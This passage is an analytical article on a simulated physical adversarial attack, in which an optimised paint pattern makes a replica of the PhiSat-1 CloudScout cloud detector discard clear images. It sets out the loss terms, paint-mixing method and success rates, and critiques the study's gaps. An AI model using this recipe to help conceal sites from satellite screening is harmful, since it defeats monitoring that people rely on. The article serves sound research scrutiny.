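Du and colleagues trained the replica on a public catalogue of 513 Sentinel-2A images with cloud masks. They cut each image into four, which gave 2,052 data cubes. They used 1,356 to train the final layers, 290 for validation and 406 for testing. They also copied the two thresholds and the doubled penalty.

| | Mission requirement | CloudScout | Replica detector |
|---|---|---|---|
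| Accuracy | At least 85% | 92% | 95.07% |
| False positives, as a share of all images | At most 1.2% | 1.03% | 2.46% |
| Memory | At most 5 MB | 2.1 MB | 4.93 MB |
| Distinct images in the dataset | – | 21,546 | 2,052 |
| Width of ground per pixel | – | 60 m | 20 m |
| Type of input | – | Radiance | Reflectance |

The replica was more accurate than CloudScout, though on different images, but its share of false positives was twice what the mission allowed. Of the 406 test cubes, it labelled 386 correctly, 10 clear ones as cloudy and 10 cloudy ones as clear. A network exactly at the mission's limit would average about five false positives in a test of this size and produce ten or more only about 3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the excess.

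That matters for the attack, because a network that already tends towards false positives may be easier to push into more of them. The replica also learned from about a tenth as many images, so it may rely on cruder cues, which could have a similar effect. Neither effect is certain, because Du and colleagues had no access to CloudScout's weights and could not compare how the two networks respond to the same pattern.

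The published training recipe also has an odd schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. The rate starts at 0.01, and the formula multiplies it by e^(−0.6k) after pass k through the data. Taken literally, this formula cuts the rate by a factor of about 8,000 within six passes. Du and colleagues trained for 300 passes in each stage, nearly all of which would then have hardly changed the weights. Either the printed formula differs from the one they ran, or the replica learned almost everything in the first few passes.

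Most of the difference in memory comes from number formats. The replica stores each of its 1,292,546 weights in 32 bits, while the Myriad 2 uses 16. Halving the precision would shrink the replica to about 2.5 MB, still more than CloudScout's 2.1 MB, so the two networks may not be exactly the same size. The format seems to matter little, since Du, Doan and colleagues found only minute differences when they moved networks of this kind from a desktop computer to a Myriad 2 device built for small satellites.

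The sensor matters far more. For the 2023 study, the researchers retrained the design on Sentinel-2 images, with band 8A in place of band 8. It reached 92.07% accuracy, but its false positive rate of 1.72% was again above the mission's limit. On images from Landsat 9, an American satellite with similar bands, accuracy fell to 66.4%, almost entirely because the network missed clouds. A version with eight bands had 52% accuracy and 48% false positives on Landsat images. Since these add up to 100%, all of its errors were clear images labelled cloudy, with no attacker involved. A pattern tuned against the replica on Sentinel-2 images might therefore behave quite differently on another camera, including PhiSat-1's.

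### Which version flew on PhiSat-1?

PhiSat-1 appears to have run a network that makes masks. Giuffrida and colleagues mention a segmentation network, and ESA published a cloud map. ESA Φ-lab, the agency's innovation laboratory for Earth observation, also described the satellite as computing cloud masks to remove cloudy regions before download. A single label for a whole image would not show which regions to remove.

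Du, Doan and colleagues list two networks for PhiSat-1: the original CloudScout, which labels whole images, and a later variation of U-Net, a common design for making masks, which labels pixels. The main evidence that the original network ran on the satellite is *An FPGA-Based Hardware Accelerator for CNNs Inference on Board Satellites*, which appeared seven months after launch. It describes that network and presents the Myriad 2 chip as running it on board. But the paper is about a replacement for the chip, and its account of the network comes from the 2020 article.

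The segmentation version therefore almost certainly flew and produced the results that ESA published. The scene-level network may also have run in orbit, because the chip accepts new networks after launch, but none of these accounts gives an in-orbit result for it. Du and colleagues attacked a design made for PhiSat-1, though probably not the one that filtered its images. It is unknown whether the segmentation network would have resisted the attack better. Du, Doan and colleagues suspected that it would be more susceptible to adversarial attacks because it has less capacity than the original, but they did not test this.

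## How is the adversarial pattern made?

Du and colleagues made the pattern by computer search. They measured 80 exterior paints, and their program mixed these in different proportions in each pixel of a 100 by 100 grid. It adjusted the proportions so that the replica detector would assign a high probability of cloud to clear scenes containing the pattern. In some versions, the program also kept the colours close to those of existing paints or matched the pattern to the surrounding ground in visible light.

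### What the attacker wants and knows

The attacker wants a pattern that causes a false "cloudy" label, can be made from real materials, and does not stand out to an analyst looking at an ordinary colour image. Du and colleagues chose two places to hide it, one in hills and one in a desert.

The attack is white-box, but the attacker cannot change the detector's weights. In *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023) consider white-box attacks hard to carry out in practice because they require so much information about the target. The group behind the cloud pattern had also assumed white-box access in an earlier study on hiding cars from a detector, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021). They wrote that this assumption holds when the operator uses an openly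 available network, or when the attacker gets access to the detector and reverse-engineers it. CloudScout fits neither case well, since only its design was public.

White-box attacks are still useful for judging defences, because if an attacker with complete knowledge fails, one with less knowledge will probably fail too.

### Eighty measured paints

Du and colleagues scanned each paint with a spectrometer, which measures how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength. They multiplied the result by the amount of sunlight at each wavelength, taken from a standard solar spectrum, and averaged it over the width of each Sentinel-2 band. The value for band 8, for example, is an average from about 780 to 885 nm. This gave 13 values for each of the 80 paints in the library.

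The simulation multiplies the pattern's colours by sunlight, but ESA has already divided the scenes' values by the available sunlight. This mismatch is one reason to doubt that the simulated colours would match those of a real pattern on the ground.

The idea of restricting an attack to colours the attacker can produce comes from work on face recognition. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues designed coloured eyeglass frames that made networks misidentify the wearer. They printed a palette and photographed it to find out which colours their printer could reproduce. They found more than 10,000, which they reduced to 30 representative colours to save computing time.

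A photograph was enough for that purpose because the face recognition networks used only red, green and blue light. An ordinary camera cannot show how a paint reflects near-infrared light, so Du and colleagues needed a spectrometer.

### Mixing the paints

In each pixel of the pattern, the program gives every paint a weight, which is its share of the mixture. The pixel's value in each band is the weighted average of the paints' values in that band:

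mixture = w₁ × paint₁ + w₂ × paint₂ + … + w₈₀ × paint₈₀

The weights must be positive and add up to 1. To guarantee this, the program doesn't set them directly. It gives each paint a score, which can be any number, and converts the scores into weights with a standard function called softmax:

w₁ = e^(score₁) / (e^(score₁) + e^(score₂) + … + e^(score₈₀))

The other weights follow in the same way. With 80 scores in each of 10,000 pixels, the search adjusts 800,000 numbers.

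An invented example with three paints and two bands shows the calculation.

| Paint | Score | e^score | Weight | First band | Second band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.79 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 1.10 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mixture | – | – | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The mixture's value in the first band is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. In the second band it is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.52.

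On a chart with one band on each axis, paints A, B and C are the corners of a triangle, and every mixture of them lies inside it. No mixture can reach a value of 0.9 in either band, even if that would help the attacker. With 80 paints and 13 bands, the equivalent of the triangle is called the convex hull of the paints. Du and colleagues also ran the search without restricting it to this region. The resulting values were widely scattered, and some were colours that no mixture of the 80 paints would produce.

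The calculation assumes that a mixture of paints reflects the weighted average of what its ingredients reflect. Real paints do not behave exactly like this, so a painted pattern may not reflect light as calculated.

### How many paints does one pixel need?

Softmax never gives a paint a weight of exactly zero, as *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) points out, so every pixel of the pattern is strictly a mixture of all 80 paints. But the weights can become very small. If 79 paints have equal scores and the remaining one scores 10 higher, that paint has a weight of 0.996 and each of the others has a weight of about 0.00005.

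Different recipes can also give the same 13 values, so a painter would not need all 80 paints for a pixel. Du and colleagues claim that 13 are always enough, citing Carathéodory's theorem, but the correct number is 14. According to *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017), the theorem states that any point in the convex hull of a finite set of points in d dimensions is a mixture of at most d + 1 of them. Here d is 13, the number of bands.

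The three-paint example shows why a match can need one more paint than there are bands. It has two bands, but the mixture (0.55, 0.52) needs all three paints because it lies inside the triangle, while mixtures of any two paints lie on the line between their corners. Softmax mixtures always lie inside the hull because every weight is above zero, so an exact match for a typical pixel in 13 bands would need 14 paints. The limit is 13 in a related version of the theorem, in which the weights need not add up to 1.

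The slip does not affect the experiments, because the program used all 80 weights throughout. The difference between 13 and 14 would hardly matter to a painter either. A bigger practical problem is that each of the 10,000 pixels could need its own recipe.

### The detector term

The program judges each version of the pattern by a loss with up to three terms. The detector term is the usual training loss for a cloudy image,

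Ψ = −log p

where p is the replica detector's probability of cloud for a clear scene with the pattern in it. Lowering this term pushes the detector towards "cloudy".

As the detector's score z rises, the term falls at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the cloud probability. That rate is 0.95 for a scene with p = 0.05, but only 0.05 for one with p = 0.95. When the program searches over many scenes, it therefore concentrates on those the detector still classifies as clear, where the attack is failing.

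Du and colleagues adapted this part from *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). Brown and colleagues optimised one patch to work in any scene, whereas earlier attackers mostly had to compute a separate change for each image. In their best-known demonstration, a network identified a photographed banana with 97% confidence, but labelled the scene a toaster with 99% confidence after they put a printed sticker beside the banana.

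Brown and colleagues attributed the effect to how such networks are trained. An image may show several things, but only one label counts as correct, so the network learns to pick out the most salient item, and the patch is more salient to it than any real object. This explanation fits the replica detector, which also gives each image one label and keeps only the strongest response from each of its last filters. Brown and colleagues expected that if a network labelled regions separately, a patch would not affect the rest of the image. If they were right, a cloud detector that produces masks should be harder to fool about a whole scene.

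### The paint term

The paint term is a non-printability score, which penalises colours that are far from the available paints:

Φ = average over all pixels of the distance to the nearest paint

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the pixel and the paint in all 13 bands. In the three-paint example, the mixture (0.55, 0.52) differs from paint A by 0.25 in the first band and 0.08 in the second, so the distance is √(0.25² + 0.08²), or about 0.26. Paint B is 0.35 away and paint C is 0.62 away, so A is the nearest paint and the pixel's penalty is 0.26.

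The convex hull already ensures, in theory, that each pixel is a possible mixture of paints. The paint term also favours colours close to a single existing paint, though a pixel can still be far from every paint if that improves the other terms enough.

Sharif and colleagues, who introduced the non-printability score, multiplied a pixel's distances from all the printable colours rather than using only the distance from the nearest one. In the example, this gives 0.26 × 0.35 × 0.62, or about 0.06. The product is zero when the pixel matches one of the colours. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé used the nearest-colour version in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), where they optimised a printed patch to hide people from a detector. They credited the score to Sharif and colleagues but did not mention that the formula had changed. Du, Chen and colleagues used the same version for red, green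 and blue values in their work on cars, and the cloud study extended it to 13 bands.

The newer formula suits a large paint library better. If a pixel is about 0.3 away from each of 80 paints, the product of the distances is around 10⁻⁴², which is too small to guide a search, while the distance to the nearest paint is still 0.3.

### The camouflage term

The camouflage term compares the pattern with a piece of ground of the same size from the place where the attacker wants to hide it:

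Ω = distance between the pattern and the ground in bands 2, 3 and 4

To compute this distance, the program squares the difference between the pattern and the ground in each visible band of each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root. A small distance means that the two have similar blue, green and red values.

Brown and colleagues had already disguised some of their patches, for instance by keeping one close to a tie-dye design. Disguising a patch in every band the network uses limits the attacker's choices, because the same values have to both fool the network and look harmless to a human viewer. With a multispectral image, the attacker can put part of the pattern in bands that the viewer doesn't see.

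A small value of Ω does not guarantee that people will overlook the pattern, because equal differences in reflectance can look unequal to the eye. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues dealt with this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) by measuring differences in a colour system designed to match human perception. Du and colleagues compared the band values directly and showed the results as pictures, in which the camouflaged patterns are less noticeable than the others.

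### Weighing the terms

The full loss is

L = Ψ + 5.0 × Φ + 0.05 × Ω

Du and colleagues chose the two weights by trial. They also ran searches without the paint term, without the camouflage term and without both, which let them measure how much each restriction reduces the attacker's success.

| Term | What it favours | Bands it uses | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (Ψ) | A high probability of cloud | 1, 2, 8 | 1 |
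| Paint (Φ) | Colours close to existing paints | All 13 | 5.0 |
| Camouflage (Ω) | A match with the ground in visible light | 2, 3, 4 | 0.05 |

The hundredfold difference between the paint term's weight (5.0) and the camouflage term's (0.05) largely offsets a difference in scale. The paint term is an average over pixels, while the camouflage term grows with their number. Suppose the detector gives a cloud probability of 0.5, so that Ψ is 0.69. If every pixel is 0.26 away from the nearest paint, the paint term adds 5.0 × 0.26, or 1.3. If the pattern differs from the ground by 0.1 in every pixel and visible band, Ω is 0.1 × √30,000, or about 17, and the camouflage term adds 0.05 × 17, or about 0.87. All three contributions are then of similar size.

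With these numbers, halving the distance to the nearest paint would lower the loss by about 0.66. The program would make that change even if the cloud probability fell from 0.5 to 0.3, because Ψ would rise by only 0.51. The detector would then label the scene clear, so a lower total loss does not always mean a more successful attack.

Eight of the 13 bands (5, 6, 7, 8A, 9, 10, 11 and 12) affect neither the detector term nor the camouflage term. The pattern's values in these bands influence the search only through the distance to the nearest paint, so they have no influence in the versions without the paint term.

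The loss also lacks a smoothness term, which would penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. All three of the earlier studies that used a printability score included one. Sharif and colleagues did so partly because cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately. Without this term, the loss does not directly penalise a cloud pattern that changes colour every 20 m, even though Sentinel-2 records band 1 in pixels 60 m wide.

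### The search, step by step

The program repeats the following cycle.

1. It converts the scores into weights and the weights into a pattern with 13 values per pixel.
2. It takes the pattern's values in bands 1, 2 and 8, varies them slightly, rotates the pattern and places it at a random position in a clear scene. The pattern replaces the pixels beneath it.
3. It runs the scene through the replica detector, whose own weights stay fixed, and obtains a probability of cloud.
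4. It computes the loss and its gradient with respect to the 800,000 scores.
5. It changes the scores a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

For the last step, Du and colleagues used Adam, a common optimisation method that adapts the step size for each number it adjusts. Thys and colleagues stress that the method works only if the program can compute a gradient through every operation between the patch and the detector's output. Rotating, placing and brightening a pattern and applying softmax all meet that condition.

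In the three-paint example, if the program raises paint A's score by 0.1, the mixture moves from (0.55, 0.52) to about (0.565, 0.525), a little closer to A. If it instead raises C's score by 0.1, the mixture moves to about (0.545, 0.516). The mixture moves less in this case, even though C is further away, because C has a much smaller weight. A paint with a tiny weight hardly affects the mixture unless its score rises a lot.

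### Why one pattern has to work in many scenes

An attacker who paints a pattern on the ground cannot adjust it for each photograph. On the next pass, the Sun will be at a different height, the air may be hazier, the fields may have changed colour, and the site may appear in a different part of the image. If the program used only one scene, it might find a pattern that depends on something peculiar to that scene, such as a bright field that already raises the cloud score.

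Sharif and colleagues faced the same problem with faces, since two photographs of one person are never quite alike. They searched for one set of colours for the glasses that worked across a whole collection of photographs, and moved and rotated the glasses slightly at each step. Athalye and colleagues generalised this idea in a method called Expectation Over Transformation, which applies random changes like those the object will undergo in reality and optimises the average result.

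Athalye and colleagues used the method to design a 3D-printed turtle that a network would classify as a rifle. The network labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints, and a turtle in two. They also modelled errors in the printer's colours, because colour accuracy varied from one print to the next.

The random changes to the cloud pattern include rotation, position and noise. Even without rotation, a 100 by 100 pixel pattern fits into a 512 by 512 pixel image at about 170,000 positions. The group's study of cars gives an idea of the ranges used in such work. Du, Chen and colleagues rotated their patches by up to 20 degrees either way, changed the brightness by up to 0.1 and the contrast by up to 20%, and added noise of up to 0.1. They also simulated snow, rain, fog and autumn leaves.

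Du and colleagues used 2,000 clear Sentinel-2 scenes to optimise the cloud pattern and another 400 to test it. Before they added the pattern, the replica detector labelled all 2,400 scenes clear, with an average cloud probability of 0.05. Any later change in a scene's label is therefore due to the pattern.

The 400 test scenes show whether the pattern works in images that the program didn't use in the search, but not how reliably it would work at one site over a year, which is what an attacker would care about. Differences between places probably include many of the changes that occur at one site, such as brighter or darker soil, but a series of images of that site would be a more direct test.

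Athalye and colleagues found that an attack generally needs larger changes to the object if it has to survive a wider range of conditions. Brown and colleagues likewise needed much larger patches for attacks that worked on any image than other researchers had needed for attacks on a single known image. This is probably one reason the cloud pattern has to cover so much ground.

### Where camouflage and attack conflict

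Band 2 (blue light) is the only band that both the detector term and the camouflage term use. Clouds are bright in blue and most ground is dark, so a change to the pattern's blue value that helps one goal is likely to hurt the other.

Paints create another conflict because the attacker cannot choose each band's value separately. Each paint has a fixed value in every band, so when the program adds more of a paint to raise the near-infrared value, it also changes the blue, green and red values.

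In the three-paint example, suppose the first band is red light, the second is near infrared, and a higher near-infrared value raises the cloud score. The surrounding ground has a red value of 0.1. Only pure paint C matches it exactly, but C has a near-infrared value of 0.1. If the attacker accepts a red value of 0.15, an equal mixture of B and C raises the near-infrared value to 0.3. With a red value of 0.2, pure B raises it to 0.5. The attacker has to give up some camouflage to gain near-infrared brightness, even though the detector doesn't read red light.

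In this example, a small mismatch with the ground brings a large gain at first. Beyond paint B, the trade-off becomes much worse, because moving from B to A raises the near-infrared value only from 0.5 to 0.6 but raises the red value from 0.2 to 0.8. In the real experiment, how strongly the two goals conflict depends on the 80 measured paints and the colours of the ground, so the results for hills and desert may not hold for other paints or places.

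## How often does the pattern fool the detector?

In the simulation, the strongest pattern, which could use any colours, made the replica detector label 97% of clear test scenes cloudy. When Du and colleagues restricted the search to mixtures of paints, favoured colours close to existing paints and camouflaged the result for a desert, the figure fell to 63%. Each pattern was a single square covering about 4% of the image. Several smaller patches with the same total area were much less effective.

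### Two ways to score the attack

Clear-scene accuracy is the share of clear scenes that the detector still labels clear, with a cloud probability of 0.5 or less. Mean cloud confidence is the average cloud probability over all the scenes. A stronger attack lowers clear-scene accuracy and raises mean cloud confidence.

Accuracy matters more than confidence to a satellite operator, because the label alone decides whether an image is lost. Confidence adds some information about near misses. One of the weaker attacks below left accuracy at 0.87 but raised mean confidence from 0.05 to 0.27. Even if the detector had been completely certain about the 13% of scenes it now called cloudy, the other scenes would still have averaged about 0.15, which was higher than before but too low to change their labels.

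Without a pattern, the accuracy is 1.00 by construction, because Du and colleagues ran Sentinel-2 images of many kinds of terrain around the world through the replica and kept only those it labelled clear. The 1.00 therefore doesn't measure the detector's quality, and the results leave out the false positives that the replica produces without an attack.

Because of the 70% threshold, some of the "clear" scenes may have contained a good deal of cloud, and the detector may have been easier to fool on those. There can't have been many borderline cases, though, because with an average starting probability of 0.05, at most about a fifth of the scenes could have started above 0.25. Du and colleagues do not break the results down by cloud cover or terrain.

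### What each restriction costs the attacker

The table gives the results on the 400 test scenes. Every pattern measures 100 by 100 pixels.

| Restrictions on the pattern | Clear-scene accuracy | Mean cloud confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Any colours | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Paint mixtures only | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Paint mixtures, paint term | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Paint mixtures, hill camouflage | 0.14 | 0.80 |
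| Paint mixtures, desert camouflage | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Paint mixtures, paint term, hill camouflage | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Paint mixtures, paint term, desert camouflage | 0.37 | 0.61 |

Accuracy on the 2,000 scenes used in the search was always within three percentage points of these values, so the patterns did not depend on peculiarities of the scenes the program optimised them for.

Limiting the attacker to mixtures of the 80 measured paints raises the detector's accuracy from 0.03 to 0.12, and the paint term raises it by another seven points. Hill camouflage on its own raises accuracy by only two points, or about eight scenes out of 400, while desert camouflage raises it by 13. Du and colleagues give no reason for the difference. There is only one hill site and one desert site, so it may have more to do with those two places than with hills and deserts in general.

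Combining the paint term with desert camouflage lowers the success rate by 25 points, more than the 20 points their separate effects add up to. This may be because few paints both look like sand and appear cloudy to the detector. Hill camouflage seems to show the same effect on the test scenes (16 points combined, against a sum of nine) but not on the scenes used in the search (12 against 13), so the hill result may be chance.

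Du and colleagues did not measure how well the camouflaged patterns were hidden, so the table shows only how much camouflage lowers the success rate. They also scored each pattern on scenes from all over the world, which makes the 0.37 an average over many kinds of terrain. An attacker who hides a pattern in a desert cares about images of that desert, where the success rate could be higher or lower.

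An attacker who wants to keep a site out of view needs the detector to discard every clear image of it. In the earlier example, a satellite took three clear images of a site in almost three months. If the desert pattern had an independent 63% chance of working each time, the chance of losing all three would be 0.63³, or 25%. For the paint mixtures without further restrictions, it would be 68%. But images of one site resemble each other, so the outcomes are probably not independent. In the extreme case, the desert pattern would always work at 63% of sites and never at the rest, and the chance of losing all three images would be 63%.

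All these results use a cut-off of 0.5. An operator could require a higher probability of cloud before discarding an image, and the two measures together allow a partial estimate of how much that would help. With the paint-mixture pattern, a cut-off of 0.67 would still have discarded most scenes, because the average probability could not have reached 0.83 unless more than half of them were above 0.67. For the desert pattern, the averages are consistent with anything from hardly any scenes above 0.67 to 63% of them.

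### Why 4% of the image can be enough

The pattern's 10,000 pixels make up 3.8% of the image. The replica's final training labels marked an image as cloudy only if clouds covered at least 70% of it, which is about 183,500 pixels, or 18 times the area of the pattern. Even if the detector mistook the whole pattern for thick cloud, "clear" would still be the right label for an otherwise cloudless scene. The attack therefore works because the network does not reliably measure how much of the image is cloudy.

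Global max pooling is a plausible cause, though Du and colleagues did not test this. The pooling keeps only each filter's strongest response, so a small area can count as much as cloud covering the whole image.

The training images may also have contributed. Few of the images in *CloudScout* were partly cloudy, so the original network could classify nearly all of them correctly by recognising the texture of a large cloud, without learning to estimate its area. The replica that Du and colleagues attacked was trained on different images, so this explanation is less certain for it.

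### One large pattern or several small ones

Du and colleagues optimised sets of four and six patches, each 50 by 50 pixels and either spread out or close together, hoping that smaller patches would make a real-world test easier. These searches used paint mixtures and the paint term but no camouflage, so the comparable pattern is the one that scored 0.19.

| Layout | Share of image | Clear-scene accuracy | Mean cloud confidence |
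|---|---|---|---|
| One 100 × 100 pattern | 3.8% | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Four 50 × 50 patches, spread out | 3.8% | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Four 50 × 50 patches, close together | 3.8% | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Six 50 × 50 patches, spread out | 5.7% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Six 50 × 50 patches, close together | 5.7% | 0.63 | 0.41 |

Four spread-out patches fooled the detector in 13% of the scenes, compared with 81% for a single pattern of the same total area. Six patches covered 50% more area than the single pattern but fooled the detector in fewer than 40% of the scenes. Du and colleagues concluded that the size and continuity of the pattern matter.

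These results allow a rough check of the max-pooling explanation. Each response in the network's last layer depends on a limited window of the image. If that window fits inside a 50 by 50 patch, a single patch can produce a strong response, and max pooling will pass it on wherever the patch lies. Splitting the pattern should then barely weaken the attack, and the distance between the patches should not matter. If the window is wider than 50 pixels, one patch cannot fill it, but neighbouring patches can each fill part of it. Splitting should then weaken the attack, but less so when the patches are close together. The results match this second case.

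The width of the window depends on the number of layers. For the ten-layer network in *An FPGA-Based Hardware Accelerator for CNNs Inference on Board Satellites*, it is 76 pixels, as calculated earlier, which would fit the results well. However, the replica seems to have had fewer layers. Du and colleagues describe four convolutional layers, and the weight counts that Du, Doan and colleagues published for their version of CloudScout, whose total is identical to the replica's, support this. Four layers of the following sizes account exactly for the 1,026,560 weights in the convolutional part:

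| Layer | Filter size | Inputs → outputs | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 5 | 3 → 128 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 3 × 3 | 128 → 256 | 294,912 |
| 3 | 3 × 3 | 256 → 256 | 589,824 |
| 4 | 1 × 1 | 256 → 512 | 131,072 |
| Added constants, one per output | – | – | 1,152 |
| Total | – | – | 1,026,560 |

If each of these layers is followed by 2 by 2 pooling, the window is only 32 pixels wide and fits easily inside a 50 by 50 patch. (A 5 by 5 filter in layer 2 and 1 by 1 filters in layers 3 and 4 would give the same total and a slightly narrower window.) Max pooling would then help explain why a small area can change the label, but not why the attack became so much weaker when the pattern was split. A large pattern has more room for different textures that trigger different filters, which could account for part of the drop, but this would not explain why spread-out patches did worse than patches close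 together.

Larger pooling blocks in the replica would widen the window, and the explanation could then still hold. Alternatively, some of the searches may have gone better than others. Six patches close together did slightly worse than four on both measures, although they should have been at least as effective because the program could give the extra two a harmless colour. This suggests that the searches did not always find the best pattern. A more direct check would be to cut the finished 100 by 100 pattern into quarters and move them apart without running a new search. If the windows are 32 pixels wide, most of the effect should remain.

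The number of layers also affects whether the results apply to CloudScout itself. If the original network has ten layers and the replica has four, the original combines information from a wider area of the image, and the smallest pattern that fools it could be a different size.

### What the experiments left out

Most importantly, Du and colleagues did not report how the detector reacts to an ordinary patch of the same size, such as a plain white square or random paint colours. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell how much of the effect on the cloud detector comes from the optimisation and how much from putting any large, bright, unusual object in the scene. *IPG* (2025), which proposes a method for generating adversarial patches, lists results for random noise next to those for its optimised patches.

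If a white square lowered accuracy to 0.30, the optimised paint mixtures, at 0.12, would lower it by only 18 more points. The attack would also be easier than it appears, because nobody would need to know the network's weights to carry it out, and large white surfaces not meant as attacks might cause images to be lost too. If a white square left accuracy near 1.00, the optimisation would account for nearly all of the drop, and an attacker would need much more information.

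A plain white patch is probably fairly weak. Small clouds are also bright and white, and a detector would mislabel many ordinary scenes if it called every image with 4% cloud cloudy, but the replica labelled 95% of its test images correctly. CloudScout also coped with Alpine snow, though not with the ice on the Aral Sea. But a white square 100 pixels wide has straight edges and a uniform surface, unlike natural clouds and snow, so the detector's response to them is only a loose guide.

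Each row of the results also appears to come from a single search. With 400 test scenes, the choice of scenes alone gives a margin of error of about three percentage points either way for an accuracy of 0.12, and about five for 0.37. Comparisons between patterns are somewhat more precise because all the patterns were tested on the same scenes. But a second search with the same settings would start from different random values and might end with a better or worse pattern, and testing on more scenes would not show how large that variation is. It could easily explain the gap between 0.12 and 0.14, but probably not the gap between 0.19 for one large pattern and 0.87 for four scattered patches.

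Du and colleagues did not test a finished pattern on any network other than the one used to make it. When they tested modified detectors, they optimised a new pattern against each one. The simplest transfer test would be to retrain the replica from different random starting weights and test the old pattern on it. This would be closer to a real attack, because the attacker would probably have to train a substitute for the satellite's network.

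Even an attacker who obtained the detector's weights might not be able to rely on them for long, because they may be updated. Du, Doan and colleagues propose adapting detectors to new sensors after launch, and found that changing 25% of the weights in a CloudScout-type network worked about as well as changing all of them. Nobody has tested whether a pattern would survive such an update.

The experiments also don't show what would happen with a detector that labels individual pixels, such as *Fast-SEnSeI* (2025), a recent onboard design that classes each pixel as clear, thin cloud or thick cloud. To get a cloudless image discarded, the pattern would have to make such a detector mislabel pixels far beyond the pattern's edges.

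Networks that label pixels can fail over large areas when an attacker changes the image data directly. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tests attacks on networks that compare two images of a place and map what has changed. In some of its examples, large parts of the maps were corrupted, and changing only one of the two images could also alter the output for the other. The attacker had access to the input images and altered them digitally, so these results do not show that a painted square could affect as much of the output.

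### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No independent team appears to have published a replication. Du and colleagues' work appeared as a preprint and in the 2022 proceedings of DICTA, a conference on digital image computing, but both versions report the same project.

Du, Doan and colleagues came closest to making a second test possible in their 2023 study, but they did not expose any of their detectors to adversarial patterns. Besides the CloudScout-type detectors, they trained versions of ResNet50, a widely used network with about 18 times as many weights as those detectors. On Sentinel-2 test images, the three-band ResNet50 was 93.1% accurate, with false positives making up 4.1% of all images.

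## Could the pattern work on the ground?

The pattern might work on the ground, but nobody appears to have built one. For PhiSat-1's camera, it would have to cover tens of square kilometres, and the sensor would not record it exactly as the simulation assumed. Tests of much smaller patches on cars and on model vehicles and aircraft have had mixed results. Few attackers would gain much from the effort, because other satellites would still photograph the site.

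### How big would it be?

Du and colleagues gave two reasons for testing the pattern only digitally. They did not control a satellite or know its operations precisely, so they could not easily arrange for one to photograph the pattern. Building it was also beyond an academic budget, because 100 by 100 pixels at 20 m per pixel would measure 2 km by 2 km. But they pointed out that solar farms and airports can be much larger than 4 km².

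Their first reason is weaker than it sounds. Sentinel-2 photographs nearly all land on a fixed schedule, and ESA publishes the images. Anyone with a pattern on the ground could wait for the satellite to pass over on a clear day, download the image and run the replica detector on it. Outsiders cannot easily check the output of a detector in orbit, though.

How large the pattern must be on the ground depends on the camera. The network receives only pixel values, so the pattern's effect depends on how many pixels it fills, and the ground area covered by one pixel varies greatly between cameras.

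| Images | Width of one pixel | Width of a 100-pixel pattern | Area of the pattern | Area of the whole 512 × 512 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 20 m | 2 km | 4 km² | 105 km² |
| CloudScout's training images | 60 m | 6 km | 36 km² | 944 km² |
| PhiSat-1's camera | 75 m | 7.5 km | 56 km² | 1,475 km² |
| Φsat-2's camera | About 5 m | 0.5 km | 0.25 km² | 6.6 km² |

At CloudScout's resolution of 60 m per pixel, the pattern would therefore need nine times the area that Du and colleagues mention. A pattern spanning fewer pixels might be enough. A cloud 2 km wide spans 100 pixels in the replica's training images but only 33 in CloudScout's, so CloudScout may have learned to react to shapes that span fewer pixels. Nobody has tested this, and the replica's poor response to patches 50 pixels wide is some evidence against it. Even a patch of that width would measure 3 km on the ground for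 CloudScout.

The Φsat-2 row makes a ground pattern look more feasible. If a satellite with pixels that fine ran a network like the replica, a 25-hectare pattern might be enough. Φsat-2's actual cloud detector has a different designer, so this calculation only indicates scale.

People already cover areas of several square kilometres. The greenhouses around Almería in Spain cover about 300 km² with pale plastic. But greenhouses and solar farms repeat one material and earn back what they cost to build. The cloud pattern has 10,000 cells, each with its own colour, and at 20 m per pixel each cell is about the size of a basketball court. If a litre of paint covers 10 m², one coat takes 400,000 litres over 4 km² and 3.6 million litres over 36 km². Soil and plants don't hold paint well, so the attacker would also need paving or sheeting underneath.

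Mixing the colours is less of a problem. The simulation assumes that a mixed paint reflects the average of its ingredients, which is not exactly true, but a painter could instead lay the paints side by side in stripes a few metres wide. If a cell calls for 60% of one paint, 30% of another and 10% of a third, the stripes would cover its area in those proportions. They are too narrow for the sensor to separate, so it would record their area-weighted average, which is what the simulation calculates.

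The attacker also cannot control where one image ends and the next begins. The simulation always placed the whole pattern inside a scene, but a satellite that cuts its recordings into tiles may cut through the pattern. If the pattern's edges are parallel to the tile grid and every position is equally likely, a single tile contains the whole pattern in 65% of cases (413² / 512²). If the pattern lies at 45 degrees to the grid, this drops to about 53%. In the other cases, each tile contains only a piece of the pattern, and Du and colleagues did not test pieces of a finished pattern.

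### What would a real sensor record?

Sentinel-2 records band 1 in pixels 60 m wide, three times the width of the pattern's cells. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, use a simple ratio for this kind of mismatch:

cells per image pixel = cells across the pattern × pixel width / pattern width

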